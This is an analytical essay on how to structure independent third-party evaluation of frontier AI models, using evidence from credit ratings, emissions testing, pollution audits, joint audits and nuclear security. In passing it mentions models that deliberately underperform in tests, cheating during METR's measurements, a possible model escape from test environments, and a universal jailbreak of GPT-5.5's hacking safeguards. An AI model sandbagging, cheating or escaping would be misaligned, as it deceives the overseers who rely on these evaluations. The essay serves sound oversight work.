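In the example with two evaluators, a report from either one costs the developer money. If the developer could publish only the more favourable report, it would have to win over just one evaluator, so separation would make its task easier.

*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2013) draws on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare requiring two decision makers to agree on a project with letting either one approve it. As with alarms, requiring both to agree lets through fewer bad projects but blocks more good ones.

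The same choice determines how much it costs to capture a group of evaluators. Suppose that each would give way for some amount of business between nothing and $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and that the developer knows each one's price. The average cost of getting a favourable decision would be:

| Number of evaluators | One approval is enough | All must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
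| 2 | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| 5 | $1.7 million | $25 million |

With three evaluators, the developer therefore pays on average half as much as with one if it needs to win over only one of them, and three times as much if it needs all three. Under a majority rule, it would need the two cheapest, at an average total cost of $7.5 million. These figures assume a separate deal with each evaluator. A developer that could influence all of them at once, for instance by threatening to end outside access, would pay much less.

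A developer can benefit from shopping even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. A developer that commits to one evaluator in advance has a 20% chance of getting a dangerous model approved, while one that can try all three and choose which result counts has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). Requiring all three to approve would reduce the chance to 0.8% (0.2³).

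This also changes how much a published approval should reassure the public. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that each evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. If one evaluator, chosen in advance, approves a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.3%. If the developer was prepared to try up to three evaluators until one approved, the chance is 5.1%. If all three had to approve, it is 0.1%. Someone reading a single favourable report can't tell the first two cases apart unless the developer discloses every evaluator it consulted.

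Differences in methods and opinions make evaluators' errors more independent. This makes a group of evaluators safer when all must approve, but it gives a developer who needs only one approval a better chance of finding a favourable evaluator. If the three evaluators always made the same mistakes, a dangerous model would have a 20% chance of approval under either rule.

Most current rules make shopping possible because they let a developer choose its own evaluator. A developer could also hire several evaluators privately and publish only one of their reports. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this, but confidentiality agreements would make it hard to detect.

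### What happened when Fitch challenged the older rating agencies

Credit rating is the best-known example of shopping for a favourable evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of securities could go to another agency. But it is hard to tell from the crisis alone whether competition between agencies lowered standards, because so much else went wrong at the same time.

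The growth of a third rating agency, Fitch, provides better evidence. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated corporate bond ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

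Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond yields, which reflect how risky investors think a bond is, less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies rated "speculative" (low) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment-grade" (high) when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong.

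Companies in the industries where Fitch grew fastest don't seem to have been harder to judge, since accounting figures predicted defaults no worse there than in other industries. Fitch's share also had no statistical link to industries' profitability or demand for debt.

Shopping may not be the main explanation. S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so companies were not dropping S&P or Moody's for Fitch. Becker and Milbourn also suggest that agencies maintain high standards to protect future profits, and that competition makes a good reputation less valuable by reducing those profits. If so, checkers can become more lenient even if no client drops them.

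Later research is more mixed. It indicates that competition doesn't always make raters lenient, but doesn't guarantee higher standards either. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have been lenient to win business, though regulatory pressure reduced agencies' incentive to do so.

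Fitch's growth also led Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, to change how its bond index classified bonds. Many investors used the index to separate investment-grade bonds from riskier "junk" bonds. Until July 2005, the index used the lower of a bond's S&P and Moody's ratings, so both agencies had to rate the bond investment grade for it to qualify. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so investment-grade ratings from any two agencies were enough.

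Suppose each agency wrongly rates 20% of junk bonds as investment grade, and their errors are independent. Under the old rule, 4% of junk bonds (0.2²) would have got into the higher category, compared with 10.4% under the new one. Wrong approvals more than double in this example, despite the third agency, because the rule became more lenient when that agency was added.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

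In New York State, privately owned garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The driver chooses the garage and, if the car fails, can take it to a different one for a retest after any repairs. A garage that passes a car that should fail may keep a customer whose servicing and repairs are worth thousands of dollars a year. This closely resembles Tirole's model, with the state as the principal, the garage as the supervisor and the driver as the agent.

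*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The pass rate rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition.

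Leniency increased most where cheating was easiest. For cars built before 1996, inspections measured exhaust from the tailpipe, and a mechanic could make temporary adjustments or secretly test a cleaner car. For newer cars, the garage read data from the car's computer. AI evaluators similarly have more freedom when they judge whether a model intended to deceive someone than when they report a score on a fixed set of questions. An evaluator under pressure would therefore probably be most lenient when judging intentions.

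New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, and new AI evaluators might be too. A newcomer without a reputation may have little to offer a developer except a favourable report, particularly if the price is fixed. Giving newcomers small paid assignments, such as repeating an established evaluator's test, would avoid this problem only if the developer didn't choose who got them.

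Garages' locations were not random, so something other than competition could explain part of the pattern, although Bennett and colleagues think differences between the vehicles are very unlikely to. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. AI evaluators may be under more pressure to please each client, because an evaluator with four clients would lose a quarter of them if one developer left, while a garage has thousands of drivers. On the other hand, lenient AI evaluations may be easier to detect, because experts can criticise them once they are published, while the public rarely sees an individual emissions test.

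Stricter standards don't solve the problem if checkers can manipulate the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. If a government tightened its AI safety criteria, reported results could improve just as quickly without any change in the models.

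### Bank supervisors who took turns

Supervisors can also reach very different conclusions when banks can't choose between them. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rating system.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The banks also reported lower-quality assets and lower profits under federal supervision, which suggests that who examined them affected what they were willing to admit.

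Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because of capture, that is, to protect their own interests, such as future jobs at banks. The states gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, had fewer resources. Their leniency was associated with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid.

Two evaluators with the same instructions could disagree because they weigh risks differently. If developers could choose between them, the stricter one would lose work even if everyone acted honestly. Alternating the evaluators in a fixed order would prevent developers from choosing and reveal how the evaluators differ, though only one would check for each danger at a time. If turns were set by date, a developer might save its riskiest release for the more lenient evaluator, so the evaluators should alternate with each release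 instead.

### Taking the choice away from the client

Defenders of using several evaluators can reply that the problem with credit ratings and emissions tests is that clients choose who evaluates them, and that competition would do less harm if someone else chose. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform based on this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat.

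Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

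For two years, a randomly chosen half of 473 plants followed a new system in which the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited the plants in the study, so they had no clients among them to lose.

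In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This avoids the problem with rewarding bad news, because auditors could earn more for accurate readings of clean plants as well as dirty ones.

The results for soot and dust from boilers (the first two rows) and for all pollutants together (the last row) show how much the auditors' behaviour changed:

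| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system greatly reduced false reports but did not eliminate them.

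The most important result for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. Nine firms worked under both in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. Neither better firms joining the new system nor a permanent sympathy for polluters can explain this, since the same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed.

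Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions and many still exceeded the limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in averages. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

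### How far the Gujarat result supports the reply

The experiment makes it unlikely that competition among checkers is harmful in itself. Dozens of audit firms were active in both years, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. The auditors became more honest despite still having many competitors, because leniency no longer won them business.

However, the new system changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if nobody checked the readings, and with back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Higher fees alone might have raised auditors' incomes without improving their reports.

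There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay mattered, although another change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone could check their work there too.

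Rotation is not enough on its own. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit one plant, but the plant still chose the next auditor. A similar limit for AI evaluators would achieve little if the developer could pick a lenient replacement.

The experiment also doesn't show that one evaluator is enough. Each plant had a single auditor, but the back-checks duplicated a sample of the work and exposed false reports at a much lower cost than repeating every audit. A public body could do the same for AI by choosing some evaluations at random and having another organisation repeat them.

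The public body would have to repeat far more than 20% of the evaluations. If each report had a 20% chance of a back-check, and a back-check always exposed a dishonest report, an auditor who falsified reports on 15 plants would have only a 4% chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁵). An AI evaluator that falsified four reports would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴). To reduce this to 5%, the public body would need to repeat about 53% of the evaluations.

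A second AI evaluation is also harder to interpret than a second pollution reading. The Gujarat auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures at the same points in the plant, whereas two AI evaluators may get different results because one wrote better prompts. Paying evaluators to agree with a second evaluation could discourage them from trying unusual methods that might find something new. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit repeated tests with fixed procedures better than open-ended searches for deception.

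Finally, honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Few AI developers face comparable penalties for an unfavourable evaluation. A government that assigned and paid evaluators but let developers release whatever they liked could expect more honest reports, but it would have less reason to expect safer models.

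## Costs and side effects of adding evaluators

Every extra evaluator costs money, takes up the developer's time and learns some of its secrets. Adding one may also change how the other evaluators and the developer behave. The calculations so far have used a fixed chance of each evaluator missing a danger, but an evaluator who knows that another team is checking may work less hard. A developer with several clean reports may also take bigger risks.

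### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites began adding security guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might introduce a fault that defeats all the other guards, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take greater risks.

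In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan uses Sagan's example of aircraft engines to explain the danger of a common fault. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first stops, but any engine can catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire. Adding a second engine cuts the chance of a crash from about 101 in 100,000 to 2.1, but a third raises it to 3.

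At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers. In AI evaluation, it could be a leak or a poorly isolated test like Irregular's, which let models into real companies' systems. A team that reads transcripts in the developer's office adds much less of this risk than one that runs hacking tests on its own servers.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that hired more guards whenever security seemed too low, but never improved its ability to vet them. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, because more infiltrators got in. The simulation used no data on real guards, so the result follows from its assumptions. Still, a developer could make the same mistake by doubling its evaluators without adding anyone to vet them.

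### Would evaluators leave the work to each other?

Sagan's second danger, shirking, resembles the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that nobody caught the mistake partly because there were so many reviewers. Correlated errors could also explain it, since reviewers reading the same documents may overlook the same thing.

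*Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which adding team members can make a system less reliable because everyone reduces their effort. But the result depends heavily on how much effort each person withdraws, as Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed in a reply to Sagan. In Sagan's illustration, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder assumptions, under which each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the chance that at least one stops an attack is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

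| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points | Bunn: minus 15% | Bunn: minus 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. Only Sagan's assumption implies that a larger force would collapse, and Bunn finds it implausible because many facilities worldwide employ large numbers of guards. He adds that no public data show how strong shirking is.

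No one has measured how much less careful AI evaluators become when they rely on each other, but the effect would have to be large for adding a second evaluator to increase the share of dangers missed. Suppose one evaluator working alone misses 10% of dangers. If two evaluators relied on each other but made independent errors, each would have to miss more than 32% before the pair did worse than the one working alone (0.32² ≈ 0.10). If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, each would have to miss more than 22%.

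Shirking also requires an evaluator to know that someone else is checking. A developer could prevent much of it by not telling teams doing the same check about each other, though the field is so small that they might find out anyway.

An extra check can even make the others more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects they would be more likely to fight if they had more colleagues. Similarly, an evaluator may find it easier to accuse a powerful company if another team has independently found the same problem.

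### Would developers take bigger risks?

Sagan called his third danger overcompensation. People who trust their safeguards may run a system closer to its limits, or ignore signs that the safeguards have failed. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. Downer (2009) writes in *When Failure is an Option* that the aviation industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. A developer with three clean evaluation reports might likewise dismiss an alarm from its own monitors.

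In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the site so little margin that a common fault easily could. A developer would have to take on a fairly large amount of extra risk to cancel out the benefit of a second evaluator. If the second evaluator reduces missed dangers from 10% to 3.7%, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, the developer would have to put forward 2.7 times as many dangerous models for the same number to get through. It could also lose the benefit by releasing a much more capable model, because each danger that got through would then do more harm.

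### Landau's defence of overlap

Landau, another political scientist, had argued in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* that overlap among public agencies could protect against failures, at a time when reformers tended to see it as waste. He opened with the example of an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could use other features of the aircraft to compensate. He wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

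Landau was right that the cheapest arrangement can be fragile. If a developer's only outside biology team overlooks a danger, nobody else outside the company is looking for it. But evaluators, unlike aircraft engines, may work less hard when others are doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier research on overlapping agencies for taking the agencies' actions as given, and so leaving out competition and the temptation to let others do the work.

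The defence also requires each agency to be able to do the whole job. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites, and Ghaffarzadegan explains that a single guard can't necessarily do the required job. The same applies to OpenAI's four assessors, since Transluce's review of the company's tests could not replace Apollo's search for subversion.

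The existence of overlap does not show that anyone needed it. Doran notes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that the US government had 82 programmes to ensure teacher quality in 2011. He attributes such overlap to congressional committees, which create programmes to protect and expand their jurisdiction. He favours a reform that would encourage overlap in designing programmes but discourage it in running them.

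AI developers could have two evaluators design tests separately and one team with good security run both sets. The model would then have one place to escape from instead of two, but a mistake by the team running the tests could ruin both sets.

### What happened when two firms audited one company

Accountants have decades of experience with joint audits, in which two firms share responsibility for auditing a company's accounts and sign a single report. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a summary by IFAC, the accountancy profession's international body, says that France introduced the requirement in 1966 and extended it in 1984 to all companies that prepare consolidated accounts. Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 until 2005, when it dropped the rule over concerns about cost and quality.

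*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014), the first theoretical study of the question, found that pairing a big firm with a small one may make audits worse. The two firms may free-ride on each other, which makes their evidence less precise. Supporters of joint audits expect two firms to notice more errors than one and to better resist pressure from management.

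Suppose an extra week of work would reduce a firm's chance of missing an error from 20% to 10%. That week prevents ten misses per 100 errors if the firm works alone, but only one if a partner independently catches 90% of errors. The firm therefore has much less reason to do the extra work when it has a partner.

The evidence on quality is disappointing for supporters. Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021), in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, reviewed it for the Dutch finance ministry and found that the vast majority of empirical studies detected no effect:

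| Researchers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lesage and colleagues | Danish companies, 2002–2010, before and after the rule ended | No link with quality |
| Holm and Thinggaard | Single and joint audits in Denmark after the rule ended | No difference |
| André and colleagues | France against Italy and the UK | No significant difference |
| Zerni and colleagues | Swedish companies, where joint audits are voluntary | Joint audits better |
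| El Assy | 32 Egyptian companies | Joint audits better |

The Swedish result is hard to interpret because companies that volunteer for a second auditor may keep better accounts anyway, and the Egyptian sample is tiny. On the other hand, the Danish and French studies in the table mostly measured quality by "abnormal accruals", accounting adjustments to profit that a company's business doesn't seem to explain. An audit could catch serious errors without changing this measure much, so joint audits may have a benefit that the studies didn't detect.

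Dijkgraaf and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoos and colleagues, who asked senior auditors and partners at a large Dutch firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some expected a colleague in their own firm to review their judgement, some worked in a joint audit, and some had no reviewer. Those expecting an internal review were the most sceptical, and those in a joint audit were the least. Hoos and colleagues suggest that the joint auditors may have felt less accountable because two firms would share the consequences of a mistake. The experiment is the most direct evidence of shirking among professional checkers, but it used a single hypothetical case.

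Joint audits cost more too. IFAC reports that in 2017 large French companies, except the very largest, paid 10–28% more for audits than comparable British ones. IFAC represents the accounting profession, which a joint-audit rule would affect, so it has an interest in the debate. By 2015, none of Denmark's 100 largest listed companies still used joint audits. This suggests that they didn't think a second firm was worth paying for, although they might also have preferred less scrutiny.

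Joint audits have made France's audit market less concentrated. Six large firms audit most of its biggest companies, while many countries depend on four. The European Commission suggested joint audits in 2010 partly for this reason, but the EU's 2014 reform did not make them mandatory (Velte, 2017). In AI, adding evaluators would similarly give smaller ones experience, so they could later replace METR, even if they added little to the accuracy of today's tests.

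### A joint opinion and two blind ones

The two firms in a joint audit plan it together, divide the fieldwork and review each other's sections. Because they don't each audit the whole company, joint audits don't show that a second AI evaluator is useless. The premium for joint audits in France is much less than 100%, probably because most of the work is done only once.

In a blind duplicate check, each team examines everything without seeing the other's results. Suppose two firms instead split the accounts, each misses 10% of the errors in its half, and its partner's review catches 30% of those. The pair would miss 7% of all errors. If both firms checked all the accounts blind, with the same 10% miss rate, they would together miss 1% if their misses were independent and 3.7% if the correlation between their misses were 0.3.

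A joint opinion also hides disagreement. If one firm has doubts and the other does not, they must settle on wording that both will sign, and readers see only the compromise. If each firm writes its own report without seeing the other's, readers can see where the firms differ and what each one missed.

The two researchers whom METR and Redwood sent to test OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 delivered a joint report. Working together made sense for two people with three weeks, but readers can't tell from the public summary how often one of them would have caught what the other missed.

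According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the Dutch markets regulator has suggested a cheaper option, in which a firm that had no part in an audit reviews it before the auditor signs. An AI developer could use such reviews for moderate risks and pay for full blind duplication only where missing a problem would be catastrophic.

### Secrets, staff and deadlines

Deep access to a model gives evaluators valuable and dangerous information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists ways it could leak. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and design. Someone who evaluates several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

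If each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and leaks were independent, five evaluators would bring the chance of at least one serious leak to almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can manage the risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and access only to what each evaluator needs.

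Those precautions take time from the developer's security and engineering staff, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Norman warns that dedicated workers will get around security rules that stop them doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. An engineer arranging access for four evaluators in one week might be tempted to give them all the same broad permissions.

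Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation, and following common standards to reduce time spent negotiating. This should help, but if the same employee handles every evaluator's requests, a misunderstanding or an unhelpful attitude on that employee's part will affect all the evaluators.

Evaluators can work at the same time, so a second one doesn't have to delay a release. But the testing period is often too short for either. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Dividing a fixed amount of evaluation time among several teams makes this worse. If every team needs two days to set up, one team with 20 days has 18 left for testing, while four teams with five days each have 12 in total.

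The shortage of people is harder to fix. Anthropic has six METR employees in its offices. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had two separate teams of that size, they would need 48 people, roughly METR's entire staff. AI evaluators that expand rapidly to meet demand could also compromise on vetting and working conditions, particularly if developers want a second team in place by a fixed date. Bunn cites evidence that some American nuclear plants did this in response to tougher rules after 2001, by making guards work longer hours, relaxing background checks and holding down pay.

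### When one deep evaluation is better than two shallow ones

Two teams that can only send prompts to a model and read its answers may both miss something that one team with access to its inner workings, training records and staff would find. The choice depends on how many of the dangers show up in the answers. Here is an invented example in which errors are independent:

| Type of danger | Two shallow evaluators both miss it | One deep evaluator misses it |
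|---|---|---|
| Visible in the model's answers | 4% | 20% |
| Hidden from ordinary tests | 90% | 40% |

The figures for the pair assume that each shallow evaluator misses 20% of visible dangers and 95% of hidden ones. The single deep evaluator finds more dangers overall if at least 24% of them are hidden. If hidden dangers, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, are also the most harmful, the deep evaluator could be the better choice even at a lower share.

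According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards that stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. This suggests that a second team with new tricks and a few days to try them is worth adding, since attackers will have ordinary access too.

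Apollo's search for subversion at OpenAI will take roughly 500 working days of staff time and depends on access to the training process. Two teams with a week and only chat access could not answer Apollo's questions about how training affects the model. A developer that can afford only one thorough investigation of deception should pay for that before hiring a second team to run quick tests.

Deep access is of little use, however, without enough people to use it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic let METR in. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal material and to leave some of it unreviewed. Security companies stand to gain from larger audits, but his objection is reasonable. Adding several people to METR's team at Anthropic might uncover more than bringing in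 a second team of six that had to learn the company from scratch. But the new people would not protect against a mistake in METR's methods, so the case for adding to the same team weakens as the team grows.

### When evaluators disagree

After the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute could not run the tests needed to check this. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

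Both findings may be correct, because they concern different versions of the safeguards. Letting the institute attack the final version was the obvious way to settle the matter, and it would hardly have delayed the release, since the institute's first attempt took six hours. Because a different team tested the final version, it is unclear whether the fix worked or the new team was less skilled.

OpenAI decided between the findings itself, although it wanted to release the model. Giving the decision to someone else would remove that conflict of interest but not the risk of error. Downer points out that the mechanism that chooses between back-up systems is a single point of failure, and that duplicating it would require another mechanism to choose between the duplicates. In the 1989 Kegworth air accident in England, the pilots of a British Midland 737 shut down the working engine instead of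 the faulty one. The vibration gauges could have revealed the mistake, but the pilots disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. People may likewise disregard a correct warning from an evaluator known for false alarms.

A developer can often resolve a disagreement between evaluators without an arbiter by finding its cause. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest, only because METR counted cheating differently in each. If two evaluators had each chosen one of those methods, they would have published very different results from the same evidence. They would have found the reason in an afternoon by exchanging transcripts and scoring rules.

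If one team produces a working jailbreak and another fails to find one, the jailbreak still works, though the second team's failure is some evidence of how hard it is to find. A third opinion is more useful when teams disagree about a model's intentions after reading the same transcript, because neither has proof comparable to a working jailbreak.

Developers could also use a disagreement to dismiss both reports, by saying that the experts can't agree. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and two independent evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous would then depend on their findings as follows:

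| Findings | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Both clear it | 0.1% |
| They disagree | 17% |
| Both raise an alarm | 97% |

A split result therefore makes the model more worrying than it was before testing, and far more worrying than one that both evaluators cleared. A developer that ignored both reports would be back at 10%. It would be safer to hold the release until the evaluators had explained the difference, and to publish both reports with a short joint note on which facts they agree on and where their judgements differ.

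## Procurement rules for several independent providers

Whoever hires the evaluators can decide in advance how much of their work another team will repeat, what happens when two reports conflict, and who takes over if an evaluator drops out. Today the buyer is usually the developer, which has little reason to write strict terms on these points. But governments have started to buy AI evaluations too, and researchers have proposed two funds that would pay evaluators with developers' money without letting developers choose them.

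### Four kinds of buyer

| Buyer | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer or donors | It can drop an evaluator that asks for too much |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's administrator | Developers jointly | Developers can leave it unless a law compels them to pay |
| A regulator, at the firm's expense | The regulator or the firm | The firm under review | The review usually comes after something has gone wrong |
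| A government | The government | Taxpayers | Budgets are small, and developers may still control access |

A developer can act fastest, because it needs nobody's permission to share its own model. It can also promise strict terms, but only the evaluators could enforce them. If OpenAI agreed to have a second team repeat Apollo's tests and then failed to arrange it, Apollo would have to challenge a company that controls its access. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for more obliging evaluators. If every evaluator asked for the same access and publication rights, a developer would gain less by switching.

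British financial regulation can make a firm pay for a review without giving it full control of the process. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a bank or other supervised firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", typically an accountancy, law or consulting firm. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI, but point out that lawmakers would have to define what triggers a review.

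This power would suit disputes between evaluators. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, a regulator could have sent another team to attack the final safeguards and billed OpenAI for the work. In such a case the regulator should choose the team itself, because a team chosen by OpenAI might hope for more work from the company. But the power comes too late for routine checks before a release, because regulators can use it only once they suspect a problem.

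The British government also buys AI evaluation directly. In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which AISI is part, hired Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous AI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the contract's total value at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and chose one. It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%.

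With 18 bidders, DSIT could probably have found two competent suppliers and had each repeat some of the other's tests. But it received only one bid for another contract, worth about £64,000, which it awarded to SaferAI, a French non-profit, in October 2025. DSIT cited technical reasons for the lack of competition. A government that wants duplicate checks should therefore find out how many suppliers exist for each task before it writes the rules.

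Between October 2024 and March 2025, AISI also had an outside contractor administer its fund for commissioning tests of dangerous capabilities, under a contract worth £2.3 million. According to AISI (2025), the aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests it had available. The arrangement shows that a government can separate administration from testing, although wanting more tests is different from wanting independent repeats of them.

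### A compulsory fund with a reserve for repeat tests

The most detailed plan for a pooled fund comes from Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026). A law would require developers to pay for evaluations in advance, and companies that build products on others' models would contribute as the market grew. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the IVOs. The administrator would be part of the designation body but have its own governance, which would exclude developers and IVOs.

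Fees would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complicated the assessment is. A publicly accountable authority would approve the budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.

The administrator would invite bids for each assignment, and interested IVOs would submit evaluation plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing, then compare prices. If several IVOs still qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition, without favouring the incumbent. A developer could object to the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not name its preferred evaluator.

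The administrator would pay the IVO at agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering a package of evidence that others can inspect. It wouldn't need to see the findings at all, so it couldn't reward a convenient conclusion. Its budget would have five accounts:

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The ordinary evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, re-tests after changes, and responses to incidents |
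| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that others can reuse |
| Public reporting | Publication of combined findings |
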